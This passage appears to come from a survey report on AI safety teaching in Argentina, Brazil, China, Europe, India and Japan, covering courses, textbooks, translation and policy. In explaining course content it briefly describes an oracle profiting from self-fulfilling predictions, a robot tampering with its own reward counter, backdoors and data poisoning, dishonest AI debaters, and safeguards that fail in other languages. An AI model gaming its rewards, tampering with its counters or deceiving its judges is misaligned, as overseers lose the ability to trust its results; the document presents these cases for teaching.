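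Seven months later the science faculty approved a much longer course by one of UBA's own computer scientists, Sergio Abriola. The course counts for up to three points towards a doctorate under Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Resolución Consejo Directivo* (2024), and Abriola was to teach it in the first term of 2024. The resolution doesn't show whether any students attended. The same syllabus appeared again that December as *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024). Neither document gives a class size or a form of assessment.

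The course is mostly theoretical. It starts with machine learning, language models and RLHF, then turns to goals. Students learn Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people reward it, and the orthogonality thesis, that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. They also study "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that search for ways to reach a goal of their own, which may differ from the one their developers rewarded. Later units cover deceptive alignment, the problem of switching a system off, containment, oversight, lie detection and governance. For governance, Abriola uses game theory to examine how competition could push developers to lower their standards.

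The ten works on the reading list are all in English, and the most recent are from 2023. Updating the list may not be simple, because the approval lasts five years only if the syllabus, hours and fee stay the same.

### An oracle and a bank run

One unit of Abriola's course is about oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers, even though it can't send money or move a robot itself. The syllabus includes "self-fulfilling prophecies" for this reason.

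Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail this month, and developers reward it for being right. Depositors who read that the bank will fail rush to withdraw their savings. The invented chances are:

| What depositors read | Bank fails | Bank survives |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 99% | 1% |
| "It will survive" | 5% | 95% |
| Nothing | 10% | 90% |

The oracle is right 99% of the time if it predicts failure and 95% of the time if it predicts survival. It therefore earns more by predicting failure, which ruins a bank that would probably have survived.

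A "counterfactual oracle", also on the syllabus, removes this incentive. The developers pick one answer in 100 at random, hide it until the month is over, and reward the oracle only for hidden answers. Nobody can react to a hidden answer, so a prediction of survival is right 90% of the time. The oracle has no information about which answers the developers will hide, so it predicts survival every time.

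This method gives the oracle only about ten rewards to learn from per thousand questions. It also doesn't make honest answers harmless. If the bank really were likely to fail, the oracle would predict that, and depositors would still rush to withdraw their money.

### Ethics and philosophy at UBA

UBA approved a course on AI ethics five years before the safety course. *Inteligencia Artificial y Ética* (Martinez and Rodriguez, 2019) sets out a plan for 32 hours over eight weeks, with 5 to 30 students and subjects such as bias in legal decisions, privacy, autonomous weapons and the rights of robots. Each class was to begin with a multiple-choice test on the reading, and students who failed more than two tests could not complete the course. The rest were to write a paper on the ethics of an application not discussed in class. The plan includes the question of how people can ensure that machines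 respect ethical principles when people can't understand the machines' reasons. This question is close to alignment, but alignment isn't among the listed topics.

*El futuro de la IA* (Pérez, 2025), a 16-hour remote philosophy seminar, devotes one of its four units to general AI and superintelligence. Students must read three chapters of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The other units cover human enhancement, uploading minds to computers, and machine consciousness. Students could finish the seminar without learning how to test a chatbot.

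### Security, design and law in Brazil

Two of the Brazilian courses combine AI with computer security. *Tópicos Especiais em Aplicações Tecnológicas I* (Universidade Federal de Santa Catarina, 2025) describes an elective at the Federal University of Santa Catarina with 72 class hours, half of them practical. *Tópicos Avançados em Sistemas de Computação* (Zarpelão, 2024) outlines a four-credit graduate course at the State University of Maringá that includes applied cryptography. Such courses may spend much of their time on using AI to detect intruders, which is different from protecting AI itself.

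Both universities used "topics" courses, whose content can vary. As with the German seminars, a lecturer can start or drop a subject without the kind of approval Abriola needed.

Other Brazilian courses are closer to responsible AI. PUC-Rio's *Projeto de sistemas de IA* teaches postgraduates from any field to design AI systems with fairness, privacy, robustness and accountability in mind. It also lists *segurança*, which, like the Spanish *seguridad*, can mean safety or security. Saavedra's 48-hour course *IA, Machine Learning e Governança*, at Mackenzie, a university in São Paulo, teaches law students the technical basis of AI and its regulation. According to Insper's *Textos de alunos avaliam os riscos das tecnologias de inteligência*, students at Insper, also in São Paulo, wrote articles about the risks of AI and submitted them to newspapers including *The Washington Post*, though they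 didn't have to get them published.

The word "cybersecurity" in a course description can also be misleading. In a four-credit course at Unicamp (2026), students learn to teach children, teachers and the public about AI and staying safe online. *Diagnóstico e recomendações automáticas IA em decisões sociais* (Ayala-Rincón, Carvalho Santos and colleagues, 2022) mentions a talk at the University of Brasília with "alignment" in its title, but the talk was part of a university open week, not a credit course.

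No for-credit AI safety course is confirmed at the University of São Paulo, PUCRS in southern Brazil, UNAM in Mexico, Los Andes in Colombia or the Chilean universities, but ruling one out would require a thorough search of their catalogues.

### Programmes run by outside groups

AI Safety Latam's course ran from 31 March to 23 June 2025, with eight weeks of teaching and an optional four-week project. Boske, a project of a company or group called Venten.ai, organised it. According to Boske's *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course* (2025), the course was free and participants could attend online or in person. They chose between a governance track from BlueDot Impact and an alignment track based on the AI Safety Atlas. The course was in English, with unspecified help in other languages.

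People had to apply for the course, but Boske didn't publish the selection criteria. Researchers from Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge helped write the materials, and the advertisement mentions them but no Latin American university. CeSIA lists the course as completed but doesn't say how many people finished it.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, says in Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* that it has run 12 courses and a research workshop for a total of just over 80 people, or about seven per course. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes one course, which BAISH calls "unofficial". It has 13 Friday sessions, nine for discussion and four for a small project. Participants need good English because they study BlueDot's alignment material before each meeting. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project.

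Participants spend two and a half hours in class and two to three hours preparing each week, or roughly 60 to 70 hours in total. That is about as long as Abriola's course, but they don't earn any points towards a doctorate.

BAISH also reports that it helped at least five members, including its own directors, get full-time AI safety jobs, and 20 join outside fellowships and training programmes. Including the directors makes the first figure weaker evidence of the teaching's effect, since people who start an AI safety group are already likely to look for such work.

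BAISH's sister programme, AISAR, is the closest to a research job. It offers six months of in-person research at 20 hours a week, with $600 a month and a computing budget (BAISH, *Our Programs*). AISAR took six scholars in the second half of 2025 and planned to take 15 in its next round. It also runs online talks, and Martinez Suñé (2025, *Seminario AISAR*) invited members of a UBA mailing list to one on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. BAISH lists a research group at UBA as another sister project, so it has links to the university, but its courses are not university courses.

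Groups in other countries offer less regular teaching, or have published less about it:

- **Mexico.** *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, an anonymous directory, credits AI Safety Mexico with courses adapted to the country and a project that monitors its AI regulation. Osmani, in Spain, and Angel Tenorio, in Mexico, arranged an online course in Spanish for February and March 2026, open to people of any level. ITAM, a private university in Mexico City, agreed to host a research programme on catastrophic AI risks with a grant of $390,155 from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. Hosting research doesn't mean teaching a credit course.
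- **Brazil.** The same directory lists an AI Safety Brazil, and a ten-day bootcamp called ML4Good has taken place in the country.
- **Colombia.** ML4Good advertised another ten-day bootcamp with AI Safety Colombia, for people in Latin America who could already write some code. It combined deep learning with governance.
- **Chile.** A "thinkathon" drew 40 students, who submitted 13 entries, according to *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*. Student organisations helped to run it, and some mentors took part remotely. The organisers felt they should have explained the difficulty of the challenges better.

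LANAIS, a Latin American network, now tries to connect researchers and policymakers across these countries. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* reports that 64 people attended the network's opening meeting on Zoom.

### From a bootcamp to a thesis

Eitan, a physics master's student, attended the ML4Good bootcamp in Brazil, then returned home and founded AI Safety Argentina, where he ran a 12-week course. He is almost certainly Eitan Sprejer, a co-founder of BAISH. BAISH lists three research papers from 2025 that Sprejer co-authored, including one at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The bootcamp lasted ten days, so he must have got most of what he needed for those papers elsewhere, including from his co-authors.

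The same list includes Joaquín Machulsky's October 2025 thesis on debate between AI systems. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't spot a lie alone will spot it when the opposing system points it out.

Eight months earlier, *Evaluación de estrategias argumentativas en debates entre IAs* (Abriola, 2025) had offered UBA students a thesis topic on debates with "asymmetric capabilities and weak judges". Machulsky's title contains the same phrase in Spanish, so Abriola probably supervised the thesis. The proposal was for language models that could lie or invent a consensus, but Machulsky used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is a simpler case where there is always a correct answer.

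In a typical debate of this kind, the debaters see a whole digit, but the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal. Suppose the digit is a 7 and the dishonest debater claims it is a 1. The honest debater can win by revealing a dark pixel at the left end of the top bar, where a 1 would be blank. A much weaker honest debater might reveal only pixels from the downstroke, which both digits share, and leave the judge guessing.

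Abriola wanted applicants to know the basics of AI safety, reward hacking and misgeneralisation. A BAISH course could teach them that, though there is no confirmation that Machulsky took one. The course couldn't provide the next step, a thesis, because a thesis has to count towards a degree and have a supervisor the university recognises.

Money can be a problem even for someone who has found a mentor. In the Manifund application *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, a bootcamp graduate in Buenos Aires budgeted $1,500 a month for rent and other expenses. Iván Arcuschin, a researcher with a UBA address, had already agreed to mentor the graduate if a larger grant came through. AISAR's $600 for half-time work would have covered 40% of that budget. In another Manifund application, *Decoding Logic*, an applicant in Argentina had a partial scholarship for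 an online research programme costing $3,325 but still needed $2,000.

A doctoral fellowship from CONICET, Argentina's national research council, can provide the salary that these programmes usually can't. CONICET's *Building Safer AI Models through Confidence Quantification* records one such fellowship, under Luciana Ferrer at the computer science institute it runs jointly with UBA. The research topic is how to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right. The holder completed a computer science degree at UBA in 2025, and the record doesn't mention any outside programme.

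BAISH has a similar problem with its own staff. It depends on 16 volunteers, and its existing grants can't pay salaries, so its directors have donated money to hire part-time help. It asked donors for $27,000, enough to fund one and a half posts for six months at $3,000 a month per post.

### The certificate on a Panamanian website

The Technological University of Panama's website has an outline for a *Certificate Course in Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, but the course is probably Indian. Applicants need a "10+2+3" or "10+2+4" qualification, the Indian notation for ten years of school, two of higher secondary education and a three- or four-year degree. The outline doesn't name a provider. India's government pays for professionals from partner countries to attend short courses at Indian institutes, so the university may have been passing on an offer for one of these courses.

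The course runs eight hours a day for two weeks. Its stated total is 80 hours, but the ten modules add up to 72. They cover data preparation, machine learning, fairness, privacy, explainability and causality, followed by a 12-hour group project. In the module on counterfactual analysis, students might look for the smallest change that would have got a rejected borrower a loan, such as a 5% higher income. The course is named as a responsible AI course, and the name fits its content, because the outline leaves out alignment and loss of control.

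### The Arab world and Africa

No university course on AI safety has been confirmed in the Arab world or in French- or Portuguese-speaking Africa. Some may exist, but finding them would require searching university catalogues in Arabic, French and Portuguese.

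## Textbooks, translations and the role of English

The postgraduate course in Buenos Aires has a Spanish syllabus, but all ten works on its reading list are in English. Freiburg uses an American book. Researchers at Fudan University wrote a book in Chinese and then published it in English, while the teachers of the ENS seminar in France wrote theirs in English from the start.

### An American book in Freiburg

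Freiburg's seminar takes its title and reading from Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. According to the University of Freiburg, students voted on the chapters by 12 November 2025 and began presenting them two weeks later, in 90-minute sessions in English. The university's page also recommends an audio version of the book, Hendrycks's video lectures, several TED talks, a podcast and, as the only local item, the university's own responsible AI group.

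The book suits a class with mixed backgrounds. Its first chapter covers malicious use, races between developers, failures inside organisations and rogue AI. Another theme is "tail events", which are rare but do enormous damage. If an AI system causes €100 of damage on 999 days and €10 million on the thousandth, the average is about €10,100 a day, nearly all of it from that one day. A tester who watches for a month has a 97% chance of missing that day.

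The publisher also released the book as an open-access title, so students don't have to buy it. Its main limitation is its breadth. In an early funding application on Manifund, the French team behind a rival textbook points out that Hendrycks gives only one chapter to the safety of a single AI system, and mostly discusses risks there. The team had an obvious interest in saying so, but the chapter list supports the criticism. A Freiburg student who wanted to learn how to examine a model's internals would need another text.

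### Fudan's textbook on attacks and defences

Yu-Gang Jiang, Xingjun Ma and Zuxuan Wu of Fudan University in Shanghai published their textbook in Chinese in March 2024. According to a bookseller's listing on AbeBooks (2024), it has 304 pages and 11 chapters. Elsevier published the English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety*, in the summer of 2025. It is probably a fairly close translation, since it also has 11 chapters and the opening ones match the bookseller's description.

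Chapters 1 to 3 introduce AI, machine learning and the basics of AI security. Chapters 4 and 5 cover attacks on data and defences against them. Chapters 6 and 7 do the same for adversarial examples, and chapters 8 and 9 for backdoors. Chapter 10 covers model theft, which the book calls extraction, and chapter 11 the future.

This leaves far more room for defence than the Zhejiang unit does. Backdoors also have their own pair of chapters, whereas the Zhejiang unit treats them as a kind of data poisoning. The separation makes sense because an attacker can install a backdoor without touching the training data, for example by altering a finished model before someone downloads it.

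The publisher says the book approaches its subject through adversarial learning and robust optimisation. Robust optimisation means choosing the model that does best in the worst case, not on average. Suppose model A misreads 2% of ordinary stop signs and 60% of altered ones, while model B misreads 5% and 20%. If one sign in 100 has been altered, A misreads 2.6% of all signs and B misreads 5.2%. B is still the robust choice, because an attacker would alter every sign that mattered.

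Jiang and colleagues wrote the book for graduate students in computer science, AI and software engineering. None of its chapter titles mentions language models, alignment or loss of control. Students would have to study these topics elsewhere, for instance in the Peking University survey.

The English title seems to have changed before publication. A bookseller's early listing gives it as *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Security*, with publication expected in February 2026. The published cover uses "Safety", but seven chapter titles still begin with "Data Security" or "Model Security". Fudan's library holds a copy of the English edition, though no course at Fudan is confirmed to use either version.

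### Fang Binxing and the safety hoop

In 2020, four years before the Fudan book, Fang Binxing published a Chinese book titled *人工智能安全*, which could mean "AI Safety" or "AI Security". The reference list of a later Chinese book with the same title confirms the year and the publisher, Publishing House of Electronics Industry. Fang is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and co-wrote the two engineering papers whose titles translate *anquan* differently.

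More information is available about *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, a 378-page English book that Fang edited later. It may draw on the 2020 book, but it isn't confirmed as a translation. It covers AI security, AI safety, ethics and "AI for security", such as using AI to detect an intruder on a network.

Gu, Wang and colleagues' *AI Security*, which seems to be the book's chapter on the subject, examines an AI system's data, framework, algorithm, model and operation for weaknesses. A flaw in the framework, the software developers use to build models, could affect thousands of models at once, even if every company had checked its own training data.

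The book also discusses the "artificial intelligence actant", apparently an AI system, such as a robot, that can act in the world by itself. Fang proposes a "safety hoop" for such systems, which the publisher's description misprints as "safely hoop". The name probably alludes to the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk controls the Monkey King by tightening a metal band around his head. Many Chinese students would recognise the image and guess that the hoop restrains a powerful machine, but students elsewhere would need the reference explained.

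The subject of Fang's English book therefore includes controlling a machine that acts by itself, which the Fudan chapter titles don't mention. If the 2020 book already included this, the later textbook covers attacks in more detail because its subject is narrower.

### From seminar notes to the AI Safety Atlas

The AI Safety Atlas began as an adaptation of the ENS seminar. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Jeanne Salle and Markov Grey started the draft while Segerie led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences. In their application on Manifund, they said they had worked on it for seven or eight months without funding and had finished about half.

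They wanted to replace reading lists of links. Understanding one blog post often requires having read three others, so a student who sets out to read one article ends up opening a dozen. In the online reading groups Grey had joined, about half the participants tended to leave by week four, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly at the end. Participants most often complained that they couldn't keep up. They therefore planned to give the draft a one-page summary of each chapter, a one-paragraph summary of each section, and appendices for proofs and code.

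The plan had ten chapters, with governance last. The writers posted at least one of them, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, on a research forum while the rest was still in draft. CeSIA took over the project in 2024. The finished version, Grey, Segerie and colleagues' *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), adds Charles Martinet as an author and has nine chapters:

1. Capabilities
2. Risks
3. Strategies
4. Governance
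5. Evaluations
6. Specification
7. Generalisation
8. Scalable oversight
9. Interpretability

The writers dropped the planned chapter on agent foundations and moved governance ahead of the technical material, so a class on policy could stop after chapter 4.

Chapter 5 divides safety tests into three kinds. For a model that might write fraudulent emails, the first test would measure whether it can write a convincing one, the second whether it tends to do so when nobody has asked for fraud, and the third whether the company's safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them. A model could pass the second test and fail the other two.

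Chapter 6 distinguishes reward hacking from reward tampering. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for every parcel it scans. It could scan the same parcel ten times, which is reward hacking, or change the number in its own counter, which is reward tampering. A rule against duplicate scans would stop the hacking but not the tampering.

Open Philanthropy funded the project. According to the team's 2025 appeal on Manifund, a Manifund grant from Ryan Kidd also supported the first six months. By then the Atlas had more than 600 pages.

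The number of users has grown, but the figures are hard to compare. The draft application counted about 100 students at ENS and 150 in other programmes over the previous year. The 2025 appeal claimed more than 400 students in six months, but the two largest figures in that total, 250 at ML4Good bootcamps and about 100 at ENS, are annual. The appeal also counts about 80 people in AI Safety Collab, an international programme, and 30 to 50 at a Canadian university. Segerie's CV (2026) gives a total of more than 1,000, which may include everyone who has ever used the book. All of these numbers come from the book's authors. The CV also lists Segerie as head teacher of the ENS seminar from 2022 to the present, which suggests that the course is still running.

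The draft application also says that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the new text to BlueDot's materials. It doesn't say how many people answered, and Segerie founded ML4Good and taught at its early bootcamps, so some participants may have answered out of politeness. Better evidence is that AI Safety Collab and the Canadian group both chose the Atlas again after trying it once. Outside teaching, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a catalogue of AI risks and remedies that builds partly on the Atlas.

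Two Hungarian teachers have also written a textbook in English, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Security* (Lendák and Kiss, 2026), which is on the website of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. It begins with lists of common security flaws, types of attacker and uses of AI in crime. The English title is probably more precise than a Hungarian one would have been, because the Hungarian word *biztonság* can mean either safety or security.

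### What exists in translation

No complete translation of the Atlas is confirmed. The team's 2025 appeal gave priority to Chinese and mentioned volunteers for French, German and Portuguese. A €32,400 budget that also paid discussion leaders and programmers was to fund a professional Chinese translation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last changed in July 2026, still lists English as the only language.

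Chinese readers are better served than most, with the Fudan book, Fang's book and the condensed version of the Peking survey. Only the condensed survey is based on an English text. In French, the clearest example is a document on how an AI developer would manage severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers it in English, French and simplified Chinese. The French version covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and *perte de contrôle*, a direct translation of "loss of control". A lecturer could use it in a class on governance, but it isn't a textbook.

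Machine translation has reached more languages. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes using Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from 2025, to translate the long essay "Keep the Future Human" into 17 languages, including Mandarin, French and Spanish but not Portuguese or any Indian language. The person who ran the project was fluent in Dutch, could "kind of" read Spanish, and called the rest a leap of faith. Newer models probably translate better, but a lecturer should still have a colleague check a translation before teaching from it.

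The confirmed material in Indian languages consists of test questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, translated or checked questions in ten languages, including Telugu, the main language of Hyderabad. The questions test whether a model's safeguards work on subjects such as privacy, crime and jailbreaking. NPTEL translates the transcripts of some of its courses, but no Indian-language subtitles or transcripts are confirmed for "Responsible & Safe AI Systems". No Portuguese translation of a major safety text is confirmed either.

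### "Alignment" in Chinese, French and Japanese

Even a correct translation can give students a different first impression of a subject. If a company trains a chatbot to flatter its users because flattery sells subscriptions, and the chatbot does so, whether it is "aligned" depends on whose intentions count.

In Chinese, alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), which means lining things up evenly. Word processors use the term for left-aligned text, and office workers use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. The first use suggests that a correct line already exists and the model only has to match it. A student who thinks of alignment this way might overlook the argument about what the model should be aligned with.

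The French term for alignment is *alignement*. The related verb, *s'aligner sur*, means to fall into line with someone, as when a shop matches a rival's prices or a politician adopts the party's position. The verb raises the question "with whom?", which is the right one to ask about a chatbot that flatters its users. But it can also make alignment sound like obedience, and a model that obeyed every user would help people commit burglary.

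Japanese borrows the English word "alignment" as *araimento* (アライメント). Drivers may know it as the garage term for adjusting the angles of a car's wheels. It therefore sounds technical, and a beginner might not expect AI alignment to involve a dispute about values.

A clear definition in the opening lecture can correct these first impressions. English has the same problem, since "alignment" can also refer to wheels, text or political parties.

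### The case for English

English gives students access to new research sooner. The Fudan book, written in Chinese, took about 16 months to appear in English, and a translation from English into Chinese could easily take as long. Online books are harder to translate because translators have to keep up with every revision. If the Atlas team revised all nine chapters twice a year and published them in five other languages, someone would have to translate or check about 6,000 pages each year.

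Even courses taught in other languages depend on English research. Ji Xiaoyu teaches the Zhejiang unit from Chinese slides, but the 2026 set begins with a conference paper, a newspaper article and a policy report, all in English. One chapter of a Chinese e-book on AI safety, possibly Fang's, lists 149 references, about three-quarters of them in English. That chapter covers the history of AI, so the share might differ in a chapter on Chinese law.

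A common language also lets people from many countries study together. CeSIA reports that one AI Safety Collab course using the Atlas had 236 participants from more than 30 countries. If the course had been divided by language, some participants would have been in groups of one or two.

Shared terminology is a less convincing reason to read in English, because English speakers don't always agree on the terms. The Atlas criticizes papers for using "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" in ways that confuse students. Reading in English doesn't solve this problem, but a book in any language does if it defines its terms and uses them consistently.

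### The case for the local language

The simplest argument for teaching in the local language is that more people can take part. BAISH's course in Buenos Aires involves two to three hours of weekly preparation in English, which would take three to four and a half hours for someone who needs 50% more time to read it. People already leave reading groups because they can't keep up, so the extra time probably leads some to drop out. Others never apply, so they wouldn't be counted as dropouts.

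Students also need to know legal terms in their own language. The EU AI Act is equally binding in each of the EU's official languages, so a lawyer in Lyon will argue from the French text. Students who have read about "high-risk systems" only in English need to recognise *systèmes à haut risque* and know what the law requires of such systems. Chinese students need the Chinese wording of their regulations even more, because an official English version may not exist, and an unofficial one has no legal force.

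People also need words in the local language to take part in public debate. CeSIA wrote its textbook in English, but it publishes its newsletter, *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, with the French text above an English version. Segerie has also spoken at the French Senate twice and appeared on national television and radio. A student who could explain goal misgeneralisation only in English would struggle to do the same.

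A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, which is why the government institutes tested ten languages. Students won't find such failures if they do all their exercises in English. Students in Hyderabad could write the Telugu questions themselves and judge whether the answers were harmful.

A course can mix languages. The Zhejiang arrangement, with lectures in the local language and sources in English, works well for graduate students who will go on to read research papers. Larger courses, such as NPTEL's, have more to gain from translation because many of their learners won't become researchers. They could start by translating material that changes slowly, such as definitions, the CoinRun example and the arithmetic of a safety test, and leave the latest results in English.

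A translator would still face some difficult choices. In Spanish, *seguro* means both "safe" and "secure", so a literal translation of "the model is safe but not secure" is *el modelo es seguro pero no seguro*. A better translation would say that the model does no harm by itself but has no protection against attackers. A lecturer in Buenos Aires could ask students to translate the English sentence, which they can't do without understanding the difference.

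## How national AI policy reaches the classroom

A national policy goes through several steps before it changes what students learn. A government states an aim and chooses a way to pursue it, such as a list of approved degrees, a grant or a compulsory course. A department then decides what to offer, and a lecturer writes the syllabus. Policies on AI safety education rarely go beyond stating an aim, and many of the courses began before the policies that might seem to explain them.

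China's ordinary AI degrees show that national policy can reach the classroom. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called on universities to build up AI as a subject. The Ministry of Education then added AI to its list of undergraduate majors, and universities applied to offer it. The ministry approved 35 universities in 2018, and more than 600 had AI programmes by June 2026, according to Zou's *Universities cater to AI study demand* (2026).

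The government can also get universities to drop subjects. Semafor's *Beijing revamps education for AI era* (2026) reports that Chinese universities have revoked or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programmes in recent years, many in the humanities, and introduced 10,200 new ones. There is no sign that the ministry has made a safety course a condition of approving an AI degree, but if it did, hundreds of universities would probably offer such a course within a few years.

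### China's clause on safety education

The clearest Chinese statement on the subject is clause 5.8 of the TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). It calls for AI safety education to develop "in parallel with AI discipline", meaning AI as an academic subject, and for schools and research institutions to train people to design, develop and govern safe AI. It also calls for support for top researchers and more safety specialists in self-driving cars, health care, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

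"In parallel" could mean that safety teaching should grow as fast as AI degrees. One safety course for each of today's AI programmes would require more than 600 courses. The phrase could also mean that students should learn about safety alongside the rest of AI, not in an optional course at the end. The clause doesn't specify which meaning is intended, sets no number, deadline or budget, and makes no particular body responsible.

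A table at the end of the framework lists measures against each group of risks. It includes training specialists as a measure against risks in how people use AI, such as fraud, weapons and loss of control, but not against technical weaknesses, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. Read literally, the table gives little support for teaching these attacks, as Zhejiang University does. The committee probably didn't intend this omission, since the clause on training specialists covers safety in general, but it shows how little guidance a department would get from the document.

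The larger problem is that TC260 writes cybersecurity standards and doesn't run universities. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, while the Ministry of Education approves degrees. Sheehan and Singer point out that the framework has mostly taken effect through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force.

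Labelling and education both began as neighbouring aims in a non-binding document. TC260 could write a standard telling companies how to label a picture, but it has no similar way to make a computer science department hire a lecturer. No grant, required course or ministry order is known to have followed from clause 5.8.

It isn't confirmed that the clause survived in version 2.0, which came out in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new scale of five risk levels and safety guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. The summary mentions education only as something AI might threaten. Sheehan and Singer quote a similar worry from the framework itself, that reliance on AI tools could weaken "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". This worry supports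 caution about students using chatbots, but it doesn't include a plan to teach them how chatbots fail.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The first version included the training of specialists as one of ten numbered governance measures. The contents list of the third version groups the measures under five headings, none of which mentions education or training. The training clause may have moved under the heading on improving "governance capacity", or TC260 may have dropped it.

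News coverage doesn't establish whether the clause is still in version 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio, lists duties for government departments, companies and industry associations, but none for universities. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that helped to draft the new version, a cyberspace research academy and a technical centre of the internet regulator. It says other research institutes and companies also took part, but doesn't mention the Ministry of Education. Even if the clause is still there, it probably has no more force than it had in 2024.

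### What the education ministry asks for

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which five government bodies issued in April, says much more about universities. Its second item calls for efforts to make AI "a public foundational course" in higher education, with materials adapted to each field of study. The plan encourages students to master the subject but doesn't require them to. But unlike TC260, the ministry can check whether universities comply.

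None of the plan's 16 items requires universities to teach AI safety or ethics. Several come close:

- **Item 10** calls for the state to develop large models for education and improve their "value alignment", security and ethics. This is a task for the people who build the models, and students don't have to learn how it works.
- **Item 13** calls for more research on AI ethics and for scientific assessment of how technology affects education.
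- **Item 16** covers the security of AI that schools and universities use. It includes reviews of education models, security standards, and measures against cheating, fraud and privacy leaks.

A university could therefore carry out the whole plan by teaching every student to use AI, checking the software it buys and funding a few ethics researchers, yet its students might never hear of reward hacking.

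The foundational course is still the best opportunity for safety teaching in China, because it would reach students who would never choose an elective. Someone has to write the materials for each field, and these could include safety without any change in policy. For example, medical students could learn to check a diagnostic model on patients from a different hospital, and law students could discuss who is liable when an AI agent makes an unauthorised payment. One two-hour class would be enough for either topic.

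Another Chinese rule is binding, but it covers research rather than teaching. On 2 April 2026, the same date as the education plan, ten government bodies issued measures on the ethics of AI research. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review projects, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Some students may learn about risk by preparing a project for review. For instance, a doctoral student who wanted to test whether a chatbot could manipulate lonely people might have to explain how the study would protect them. But a university can review projects without teaching its students about AI risk.

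The ministry also controls the national catalogue of undergraduate majors and added 38 majors to it in 2026. None of them is confirmed as a degree in AI safety, but a department can usually start an elective on the subject without a new catalogue entry.

A separate degree would require permanent teachers and compulsory courses, so the subject wouldn't depend on one enthusiastic lecturer. But other AI students could conclude that safety was someone else's job. If clause 5.8 means that safety should accompany all AI teaching, a compulsory course in the existing 600 programmes would do more to achieve that than a new major at ten universities.

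### The EU's duty to train staff

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on "AI literacy", is law, unlike clause 5.8. It took effect in February 2025 and requires organisations that supply AI systems, or use them in their work, to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about those systems. How much they need to know depends on what they already know, what they use the system for and whom it affects.

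The duty applies to universities only as users and suppliers of AI. A university that uses AI to sort applications must train the admissions officers who work with it, but it doesn't have to teach AI safety to its computer science students, or even offer them a course on AI.

Article 4 might still increase demand for such courses. A bank that has to train its staff could pay a university to do it, or prefer to hire graduates who already understand the risks. But a short internal course will often be enough. An accountant who uses a chatbot needs to know that it can produce false figures and that confidential files shouldn't go into it, and can learn both without studying technical topics such as goal misgeneralisation.

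In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the duty. Organisations would no longer have a general obligation to train their staff, though the Commission and national governments would encourage them to do so. The outcome, which isn't confirmed, matters to employers but makes little difference to degree courses, because neither version of the duty specifies what universities must teach their students.

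EU funding can reach the classroom more directly. Politecnico di Torino's online module on faulty chips comes from an EU-funded project, and its students learn what the AI Act requires. The link from policy to teaching can be traced through the grant to a published outline. However, the aim was to build European expertise in chip design, and the teaching on AI safety was a by-product.

### India, Japan and Brazil

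India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, was to work through a network of universities and other partners rather than a single large laboratory. This should help its work reach students, because its researchers may also teach. For example, a lecturer who developed a bias test for Indian languages could set it as an assignment the following term. No credit course is confirmed to have started this way.

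The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the country's technology ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary. Their aims include training and public awareness, and the risks they list include loss of control, but they don't require any degree to cover AI safety. NPTEL, a publicly funded course programme much older than the guidelines, does reach students across India. Its course on responsible AI came from three researchers rather than a government order.

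Japan has carried general AI teaching all the way from national policy to the classroom. Its 2019 AI strategy set a target of about 500,000 students a year learning the basics of mathematics, data science and AI. A group of universities drew up a model curriculum, and in 2021 the government began to accredit programmes that met its criteria. The curriculum includes the precautions people should take with data and AI, such as protecting privacy, so national policy does bring some teaching on responsible AI into ordinary Japanese classrooms. There is much less evidence that national policy reaches the graduate class at Shibaura Institute of Technology. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published guides to testing AI systems that would suit the class well, but the Shibaura syllabuses list no guest from the institute. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly about research and use, and doesn't require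 a safety course.

Brazil's government published a national AI plan in 2024 that includes training. That December, the Senate passed a bill to regulate AI according to risk and sent it to the lower house. Neither the plan nor the bill is known to have led to a safety course. Law courses are more closely connected to policy because they teach regulation. If Congress changes the bill, a lecturer at Mackenzie has to change the class, even though no official has asked for it.

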